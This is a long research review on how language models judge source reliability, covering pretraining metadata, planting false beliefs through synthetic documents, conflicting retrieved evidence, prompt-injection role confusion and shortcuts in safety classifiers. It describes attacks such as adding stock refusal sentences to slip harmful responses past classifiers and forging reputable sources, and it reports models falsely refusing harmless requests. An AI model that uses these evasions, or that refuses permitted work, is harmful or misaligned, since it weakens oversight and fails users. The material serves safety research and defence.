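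However, the models learned from the token which texts were worth memorising, not which were true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a text was useful in this experiment if documents about its subject were frequent, whereas in their own experiment it had to agree with other data. A false biography that appeared 100 times would have been just as useful in this experiment as a true one. In real data, too, a falsehood can be worth memorising if it is repeated often.

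### Web addresses in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li compared their token to a site name such as wikipedia.org, and others soon tried real site names. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site name in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining and used plain text for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without site names averaged 55.7% after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach the same average as the first model.

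Training on plain text at the end was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3%, because it had come to depend on them and the tests didn't include them.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found a larger saving in training data by attaching full web addresses to 90% of the text throughout training. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question followed five worked examples. With those examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. Without them, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt lets the model infer what kind of text it is dealing with.

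They also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule and found no gain, with an average of 46.7% after five examples. The two groups used different training data and test software, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

### Coarse and fine quality scores

If models benefited from learning which pages are good, telling them directly should help. Fan and colleagues replaced each page's address with a quality score, a classifier's rating of how educational the page was. The score didn't help, and using both cancelled the address's benefit. But their dataset contained only pages rated 3, 4 or 5, so the score distinguished only three levels of quality.

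*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a finer version of the same score, which ran from 25 to 50. It also tried placing the information after the text, so that the model had to predict it. With five worked examples, the averages for nine tests were as follows.

| Information given with each text | Before the text (%) | After the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
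| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, 26 levels | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

When the scores were placed before the text, the fine score sped up training about as much as the address did, while the coarse score did not help. The earlier negative result therefore probably occurred because the score was too coarse. When the scores were placed after the text, the coarse score did better than the fine one. Fan and colleagues think the model trained with fine scores became too specialised in predicting the exact score. Their probes give some support for this, since that model represented quality slightly better and topic worse.

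But that reversal comes from a single test, Social IQA, which asks questions about social situations. On it, the model that had to predict fine scores got 36.5% and the one that predicted coarse scores got 40.6%. Both averaged 48.0% on the other eight tests, so the reversal may not reflect a general effect.

The result with the five meaningless tokens is more informative. These tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information about its source, but the model still gained 0.4 points. Empty markers without the five tokens gave no gain. In the trained model, attention to the tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, so the model may have used them to store information it had inferred from the text. All these differences are small, and each average comes from at most three training runs.

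### Reliability or grouping?

Gao and colleagues also replaced every site name with a random string and again got an average of 56.7%. They conclude that the addresses mainly serve to group documents. The test shows that the model doesn't need to know what an address means, but it can't separate grouping from learning reliability, because a string that appears on every page of a site also lets a model learn how dependable that site is. The tags Krasheninnikov and colleagues used were random strings too, and their model learned to treat the sources differently.

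Their test with topics is better evidence for grouping. A language model wrote a two- or three-word topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and training with these topics gave an average of 56.6%. Such a label helps predict the text but gives little evidence about whether it is true.

The address also contains information unrelated to reliability, since the rest of the address after the site name often works as a short summary of the page. Fan and colleagues got 47.2% when they trained with the site name alone, 46.9% with only the rest of the address, and 47.7% with both. Only the site name identifies the source, and it produced about half of the gain.

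The trained models respond to the reputation of a web address, at least in the sense that they imitate the text that usually follows it. Gao and colleagues put different addresses in front of the questions in a test of common sense. Their model scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan. An address they made up, factquizmaster.com, also improved the results on questions of this kind. The model can't have learned from training how reliable a nonexistent site is, so it presumably inferred from the words in the name that correct answers were likely to follow. It might make the same inference about a disinformation site with a respectable name.

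The standard tests don't do much to settle the question, because better scores can come from learning faster in general. Training with site names raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training an ordinary model on 50% more data raised it to 37.8%. Fan and colleagues' probes recovered document quality better from models trained with web addresses than from ordinary models, but quality here means educational value as judged by a classifier, and a clear, instructive page can still be wrong.

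The experiment with random tags is better suited to the question because its two tags marked equally large groups of documents with the same format and subject matter, so grouping alone would not make the model learn more from one group than the other. None of the pretraining studies includes an equivalent test. Such a test would train a model on pairs of sites that match in topic and style but differ in accuracy, then on new claims from both, and check which claims the model repeats when the prompt does not mention the source. Until someone does this, there is fairly good evidence that pretrained models benefit from grouping but only weak evidence that they learn reliability from source tags.

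### False documents after pretraining

What a model learns about sources in pretraining also has to persist through later training. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training. The closest evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In this technique, a language model writes thousands of papers, news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true, and researchers then train another, already finished model on them. Safety researchers use this to study how a model would behave if it held a particular belief.

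In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe false claims learned in training. They measured this "belief depth" by whether the model applies a claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

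One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The tests included tasks that don't ask about the claim directly, such as writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the claims, the trained models used the false information in such tasks. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense made them only slightly less likely to accept the claims. Longer reasoning also made hardly any difference with another model, Qwen3-32B.

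The model's belief in blatantly false claims was less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the error when the researchers asked it to find what was wrong with a text that stated the law.

Slocum and colleagues found similar evidence inside the models, using probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. This suggests that fine-tuning preserved a distinction between true and false but led the models to represent the implanted claims as true.

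They also trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, using a smaller model into which they had put 20 false and 20 true claims. The probes found most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The model's earlier training contained little or nothing that contradicted these claims.

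A model's resistance thus depended heavily on how much it had already learned to the contrary. We would expect this from a model that judges claims by how well they agree with other text, which training on random tags rewarded. Thousands of synthetic documents agree with one another, and many imitate kinds of writing that are usually accurate. A reader who knew where the documents came from would discount them, but nothing in this fine-tuning rewards the model for doing so.

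### Real and invented things

Such training can also affect the model's judgments about things the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. They asked the model whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability it gave to "real". Some were real, and others were inventions the model could not have encountered before, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The separation score is the average probability for 24 real things minus the average for 24 invented ones, so a perfect score is 1.

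The original model scored 0.938, but after fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact, it scored 0.620. The probability it gave that real things were real stayed between 94.6% and 96.3% throughout, so almost all of the drop came from the invented ones. The original model gave those at most a 2.5% chance of being real, while the fine-tuned model gave them about a one-in-three chance.

Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics did not change beyond the usual noise, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the damage. The documents probably caused the damage by repeatedly presenting unfamiliar names and details as real, in training that never penalised the model for accepting them.

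Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They wanted the model to accept any fact placed in the tag. It kept a separation of 0.842, considerably more than the models trained on one fact each.

The model learned to trust the tag because the document that followed always agreed with it, even though most of the facts were false. This trust extended to facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions about such facts, the original model answered as if they were true, without attributing them to the prompt, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

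The tag alone was probably not enough to stop the model from acting on false facts when the tag was absent. About 6% of the training examples were conversations, including ordinary untagged requests that the model learned to answer as the original model would have. A version trained only on the tagged documents acted on false facts 56% of the time even without a tag. Because every document it trained on had a tag, training never required it to behave differently without one.

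## Do models weigh source reliability when documents in front of them conflict?

A chatbot that searches the web must often answer from several documents that disagree. The prompt includes each document's source, so experimenters can swap the sources, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. This makes a model's use of source reliability much easier to study in this setting than in pretraining.

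Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables gave different values for one attribute, such as nationality, and the model had to choose between them. The sources were also invented: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The models had therefore read nothing by these sources in training and could judge them only by type.

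If C is the prompt without sources and C′ the same prompt with them, the preference for the source of table A is

P(A | C′) − P(A | C),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer. The subtraction removes any tendency to pick one value because it sounds more likely.

Every model preferred a claim with a source to a claim without one. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. They presumably learned these associations from their training text. When given the option to answer "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the prompt settled the question.

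### Printing a claim twice

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weakest type of source, social media users, an advantage over the strongest, a government agency. In three arrangements, the agency supported one value and the users supported the other.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) | Claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users as its source | 6.2 | Government |
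| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

A second user made little difference when the table appeared once, but printing the table twice reversed the models' preference even when no new source supported it. The models do prefer some sources to others, since changing only the sources changes their answers. But repetition, which gives no information about reliability, can override that preference. Pretraining may explain why repetition has such a strong effect. Text that has already appeared twice in a document is likely to appear again, whoever wrote it, so a model lowers its loss by giving that text a higher probability.

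Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer prompts in which one table appeared twice the same way the original model answered them without the repetition. The training prompts used only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users.

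This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government one from 45.9 to 9.6 points, or by 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When the repeated claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%. These are good results for sources that were absent from the training. However, the training rewards the model for treating a repeated table as if it had appeared once, and doesn't teach it when a second report adds evidence.

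### Ignoring a source altogether

Choosing the better of two sources only requires a ranking. Sometimes a model should disregard a source even though nothing else in the prompt answers the question. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (for "Synthetic Media Literacy"), tested both abilities. They divide sources into three kinds:

- Trustworthy sources, such as encyclopedias and respected newspapers, have editors who review their factual claims.
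- Potentially trustworthy sources, such as forums and blogs, also carry jokes, anecdotes and misinformation.
- Objectively untrustworthy sources are fictional or have no identifiable author.

GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, including Encyclopedia Britannica, 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address. In the first task, only a dubious document contained the answer to the question, and the tested model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different numbers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using claims from the unreliable document. Every prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

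The 4chan results show how much the task matters. The last two columns are averages over conflicts or pairings with Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia.

| Model | Repeats 4chan's answer when it is the only one (%) | Fails to give the reliable answer in a conflict (%) | Uses 4chan's claim in a summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 20.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 11.2 | 26.1 |
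| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 2.6 | 27.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 2.3 | 48.4 |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They handled conflicts best, but the figures don't quite support Ahdritz and Kleiman's conclusion that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at ignoring 4chan and at keeping it out of summaries, but o3 and o4-mini almost always repeated a lone 4chan claim, and o3's summaries were worse than GPT-4o's. Results were similar for fan fiction and unattributed documents, except that Gemini repeated lone claims from fan fiction 71% of the time.

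All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and needs corroboration, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. A slight preference for the better source is enough to determine which of two conflicting numbers a model uses, but it doesn't stop the model from copying a claim that no other source contradicts.

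### Users, documents and the model's own knowledge

Because these tests used invented facts, the models could not check the claims against what they already knew. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, which models can often answer unaided. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt included a claim from the user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

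The document's claim had more influence than the user's in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training increased the document's relative influence. In the Llama family, the average ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 in base models to 0.85 in post-trained ones. Wording also affected the ratio, which averaged about 0.85 across all models when the claims only stated an answer. When the claims were worded more naturally and referred to the details of the question, it rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, so the source made almost no difference.

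In this experiment, a claim's source did not indicate whether it was correct, so a model could do well only by judging the claims themselves. Most models tended to accept claims whether or not they were correct. When their own answer was wrong, they adopted a correct claim 87% of the time if it came from the user and 90% if it came from a document. When their own answer was right, they kept it against a wrong claim only 41% of the time if the claim came from the user and 31% if it came from a document.

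Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, either on questions alone or on a mixture of all 13 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Keeps a right answer against a wrong claim (%) | Accepts a correct claim after a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | Questions alone | 38 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixture | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 18 | 92 |
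| Qwen3 8B | Questions alone | 31 | 88 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mixture | 67 | 65 |

The paper presents this as better discrimination between helpful and harmful claims. Some of the change is a general resistance to changing answers, since both models also became less likely to accept corrections. But resistance to harmful claims rose by more than acceptance of corrections fell, and Qwen's accuracy when the user and the document disagreed rose from 60% to 74%.

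Neither model can have learned from this training which source to trust, because users and documents were each right half the time. The mixture rewards checking a claim against the model's existing knowledge. This helps with arithmetic but not with unfamiliar facts, where the source may be the only evidence.

### When repetition is evidence

Models can be right to give a repeated claim more weight when its sources are independent. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same car, their agreement is some evidence that the description is accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the correct weight of each report can be calculated. Suppose that a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and that three reports, each right 65% of the time, all support it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the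 claim is true rises to 86%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, it rises to 74%, and at 0.6 to 69%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability is 65%, the same as with one report.

So the mistake is to give copies the weight of independent reports. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, printing one social media user's table twice had nearly the same effect as presenting two users, who might have been independent.

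An experiment that tests whether a model distinguishes independent confirmation from copying should keep the number of reports, the speakers and the wording the same, and change only whether the reports come from one observation or several. It also needs a single-report condition for comparison. If the model makes this distinction, copied reports should shift its answer about as much as the single report does, and independent reports should shift it more.

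Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) included the single report in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They first found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles closely matched an article from another outlet, so copying is common in the text that a search returns. They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

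| Model | One report (%) | Three copies, three outlets (%) | Three copies, one outlet (%) | Three outlets, with a note that all are reprints of one story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 0 |

Llama responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both outlets and repetition. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note consistently, but it overcorrected. Three reprints of a story still count as one report, so its acceptance rate should have stayed near 64%, yet it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about how many reports there were.

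### Newer models

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, and one part of its benchmark changed only the origin of the reports. Two speakers passed on either the same original observation or two separate ones, and the prompt said which. This difference changed the models' choices by 59 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. Repeating a single report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points. So at least some models distinguish confirmation from copying when the prompt states where each report came from. But GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect of independence in another part of the benchmark, where the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence also varied.

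Zhang and colleagues also tested reliability directly, using two sources that disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records.

| Model | Identifies the more reliable source (%) | Change in choices after the exchange (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
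| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always tell which source had the better record, but the record had no effect on its choices. This is another case of a model having information it does not use, shown here by asking the model rather than by probing it. A similar model, Qwen3.5-27B, began to use the records when the prompt restated the relevant facts, which raised the effect of the exchange from 1 to 26 points. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.

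The same gap appears with real documents. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 published papers on clinical trials. The model correctly identified which of two papers came from a new trial ten times out of ten on each of three medical topics. But when it had to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five. On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. Five topics is a small sample, though the repeated runs make chance slips unlikely.

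The strongest models released in late 2026 can weigh sources almost perfectly when the prompt gives their reliability in numbers. Shao and colleagues stated in each prompt how reliable the reports were and how strongly their errors were correlated. All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without extended reasoning, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones.

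An instruction to count each source only once corrected Haiku's error for fully dependent reports, but made all three models less accurate when the reports were independent. Training a model to disregard all repetition would probably also make it less accurate on independent reports.

Web pages seldom state how correlated their errors are. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words without giving the figures, Opus and Sol matched the exact probability in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, although nobody could have calculated it exactly from the remaining information. A model reading the web would also have to work out which pages are copies, perhaps from mistakes they share. It also can't assume that a page comes from the source it names. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to a message even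 when nothing in the conversation authenticates it, so a forger can exploit a model's preference for reputable sources by adding a respected name to a false report.

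## Does safety training teach the intended distinction or a cue that accompanies it?

A chatbot's software tracks the source of each piece of text and marks it with a role tag, such as the system tag for the operator's instructions. A respected name inside a document, by contrast, doesn't prove who wrote it. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which it follows text with the system tag and treats other text as material to work on. They also train it on requests that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless.

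Training on labelled data can still fail to require the intended distinction. Suppose that in every training example the system message comes first and sets a task, such as translating a text, and the user message comes second and contains the text. A model could learn to obey whatever has the system tag, whatever comes first, or whatever looks like one of the usual tasks. All three rules give the same answers and the same loss, so the data do not favor the rule based on the tag. Only examples in which the tag, position and type of task point to different instructions would give the rules different losses.

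### Tags, tasks and positions

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these rules fine-tuned models learn. They had noticed that researchers put hostile instructions only in the user's message when training and testing defences against prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page is meant to override the model's instructions. A model could therefore pass the tests by recognising hostile phrasing, whatever the role of the text that contained it.

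They first tested a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned with a published method of this kind. System messages instructed the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The experimenters then added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the user message or the system message. A model that respects roles should keep refusing in the first case and comply in the second. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had removed nearly all of its sensitivity to roles.

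Wang and colleagues trained a model only on harmless examples and tested it on hostile ones, so that it could not succeed by memorising hostile phrases. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read either as material for the task or as requests. For instance, one system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply was "Hypothetical". In the test, the system message told the model to check a password, and the user messages came from four collections of hostile inputs.

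The fine-tuned model did much better than the original but made some odd mistakes. For example, it followed a user's request to check the grammar of a sentence, apparently because system messages had set similar tasks in training. The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in held-out examples. The model's answers would have changed if it had relied on the tags, but they stayed largely the same, so it was identifying instructions by the type of task.

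Wang and colleagues added swapped examples to the training data, which made the type of task useless as a cue. The retrained model scored well but often failed when a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the password task. In a simplified version of the test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after the task.

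Two further experiments isolated the cause. In one, the researchers inserted empty tokens before the task. In the other, they changed only the position numbers, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. As the task's distance from the start grew, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction, although its wording and tag stayed the same. The model had learned to prioritize text near the start and treated all later text alike.

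Wang and colleagues suspect that this cue was easy to learn because pretrained models already mark the first tokens of a text strongly. Role tags, by contrast, are rare in pretraining data.

Adding examples with general sentences before the task also reduced the reliance on position. But each addition to the data makes only one cue uninformative. Swapping the messages did this for task type but left position informative, so the model used position. Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to keep appearing. Two cases can't establish that. But in both, the model scored well before anyone found the cue, so good scores after the next correction wouldn't show that the model had begun to use the tag.

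### A gap in the position numbers

Their alternative was to strengthen the signal that marks the role. If the last system token has position number k, the first user token normally has k + 1. Wang and colleagues gave it

k + 1 + d

instead, where d was 256 or 512, and kept the order within each message. The table shows how often Llama responded correctly to the hostile inputs.

| Collection of hostile inputs | Before fine-tuning (%) | First training set (%) | First training set with gap (%) | Swapped examples added, no gap (%) |
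|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped on three of the four collections. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, it raised scores on the two TensorTrust collections from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%, while scores on the other two were already at or near 100%. Training the model's vectors for the role tags themselves had little effect. The gap barely reduced performance on ordinary inputs, where Llama's accuracy at checking passwords fell from 98% to between 96% and 97%.

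On these collections, the swapped examples helped Llama at least as much as the gap did, and usually far more. The gap helped most against the cue that swapping had left in place. Among models trained on the swapped examples, those with the gap handled general sentences in front of the task better than those without it.

The gap adds another signal that always agrees with the tag, because the software sets both, but it doesn't teach a model to read the tag. Nobody can imitate the gap by choosing their words, which matters because wording can outweigh the tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models' internal representations of roles followed the style of a text more than its tag.

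### Classifiers that mistake refusal for safety

Software cannot tag a text as harmful in advance, so a model has to judge harmfulness from the text itself. Many chatbots work alongside a safety classifier, a separate model that reads a request and a response and decides whether the response is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of labelled responses that developers use to train such classifiers. Developers often take the harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. The counts below cover responses to harmful requests.

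| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would correctly label 89% of the responses in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. A response can contain both a refusal and harmful content, but none in WildGuardMix does, so once a classifier trained on it has recognised a refusal, judging the rest of the response can't reduce its loss.

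To test whether classifiers had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They tried three such sentences and, for comparison, three sentences that expressed no refusal. The table gives the share of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed a correct verdict to "harmless".

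| Classifier | Training data | Refusal added (%) | Other sentence added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
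| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The effect was largest in the classifiers whose training data had the imbalance. It was almost absent in the two trained on Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 safe responses that offer alternatives, explain dangers or redirect the conversation. Although these additions don't pair refusals with harmful content, they may help because a classifier that relied only on refusals would misjudge many of them.

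The training data could explain the pattern, but the classifiers also differ in size, base model and training method. Training one classifier on both kinds of data would be a firmer test. The 114 exceptions in GR-Train, about 0.6% of its refusals, were evidently too few to remove the shortcut. Size also seems to matter. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller version was more susceptible, by six to seven percentage points on average across two test sets and three places in the response.

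The classifiers responded to whether the added text expressed a refusal, not just to single words. In WildGuard, the effect grew as the added sentence expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment that expressed no refusal had no effect. Five classifiers also label whether a response is a refusal. When an added sentence changed their harm label, it changed the refusal label in only 19% to 66% of cases. So a classifier could label a response harmless while still labeling it as complying with the request.

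### What switching off components revealed

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of seven classifiers that produced the shortcut. They froze the weights and searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that would reproduce the mistaken verdicts on their own, while the rest of the classifier would give the correct ones.

Switching off the chosen components, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%. The search used only refusals at the start of a response, but the intervention also worked on refusals in the middle or at the end and on other test sets. The classifiers recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, with an average F1 score of 86.6% compared with 87.1%. Recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety therefore depend on partly different components. Like the networks that could recognise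 birds but gave too much weight to the background, the classifiers had learned the intended feature and could use it once the cue had less influence.

Part of the improvement came from giving more "harmful" verdicts. The scores for Llama Guard 3 1B imply that the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. The separation is also incomplete. In WildGuard, switching off neurons alone stopped refusals at the start of a response from changing any verdicts, but it also reduced the F1 score for harmfulness from 75.9% to 41.6%. The best result required combining neurons and attention heads.

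### How stock refusals cause false refusals

Learning to write stock phrases can also cause a chatbot to make the opposite mistake. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studied false refusals, in which a model turns down a request like "How do I blow up a balloon?" that is harmless but resembles a harmful one. In safety training data, the answer to a harmful request usually contains a stock statement that the model can't help and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

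Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often two of the models then answered harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often they complied with harmful ones. For harmful requests, it gives the higher rate from two tests.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answered (%) | Mistral 7B, harmless answered (%) | Mistral 7B, harmful answered (%) |
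|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 40 | 2 | 52 | 1 |
| Statement alone | 46 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Rationale alone | 65 | 6 | 76 | 6 |
| Rationale in general terms | 63 | 3 | 75 | 4 |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 75 | 5 | 84 | 8 |

Leaving out the statement greatly reduced false refusals, and naming the requested action reduced them further. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across these versions, though Mistral became slightly less safe. It complied with up to 8% of harmful requests after training on the most specific rationales, compared with 1% after training on the usual format. On four tests with more devious requests, training on rationales alone worked about as well as training on the usual format.

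Training on refusals with a stock opening probably teaches the model to rely on suspicious words because, at the start of its answer, it only has to decide whether to refuse. With only 256 harmful requests to learn from, a suspicious word is often enough to make that decision. If the refusal instead begins by explaining why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to represent what the request is about to predict the first words.

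Further experiments with Llama support this explanation. In one, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The model answered only 45% of the harmless requests, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening that occurs only with harmful requests seems to cause most of the refusals of harmless requests, whatever it says. In another, they replaced the usual statement with 15 differently worded ones. The model then answered 55% of the harmless requests, up from 40% with the usual statement but still below the 65% with rationales alone.

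In the third, they added the statement only when a request contained one particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% or more when the statement was tied to other words. The result for "money" is less clear. The share fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was tied to that word, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was tied to any of the other four.

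Kim and Kim also measured which words in a harmless request most affected the first token of Llama's answer. After training on rationales alone, the most influential words were relevant to the request's meaning in 78 of 79 requests from one test. After training on statements followed by rationales, they were relevant in only 7 requests, risky-sounding in 48, and uninformative in 24.

### Training that changes only the first words

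*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed how models begin their replies. When the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B were given harmful requests, over 96% of their replies began with one or two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues also compared each safety-trained model's token-by-token predictions on harmful answers with those of its base model. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

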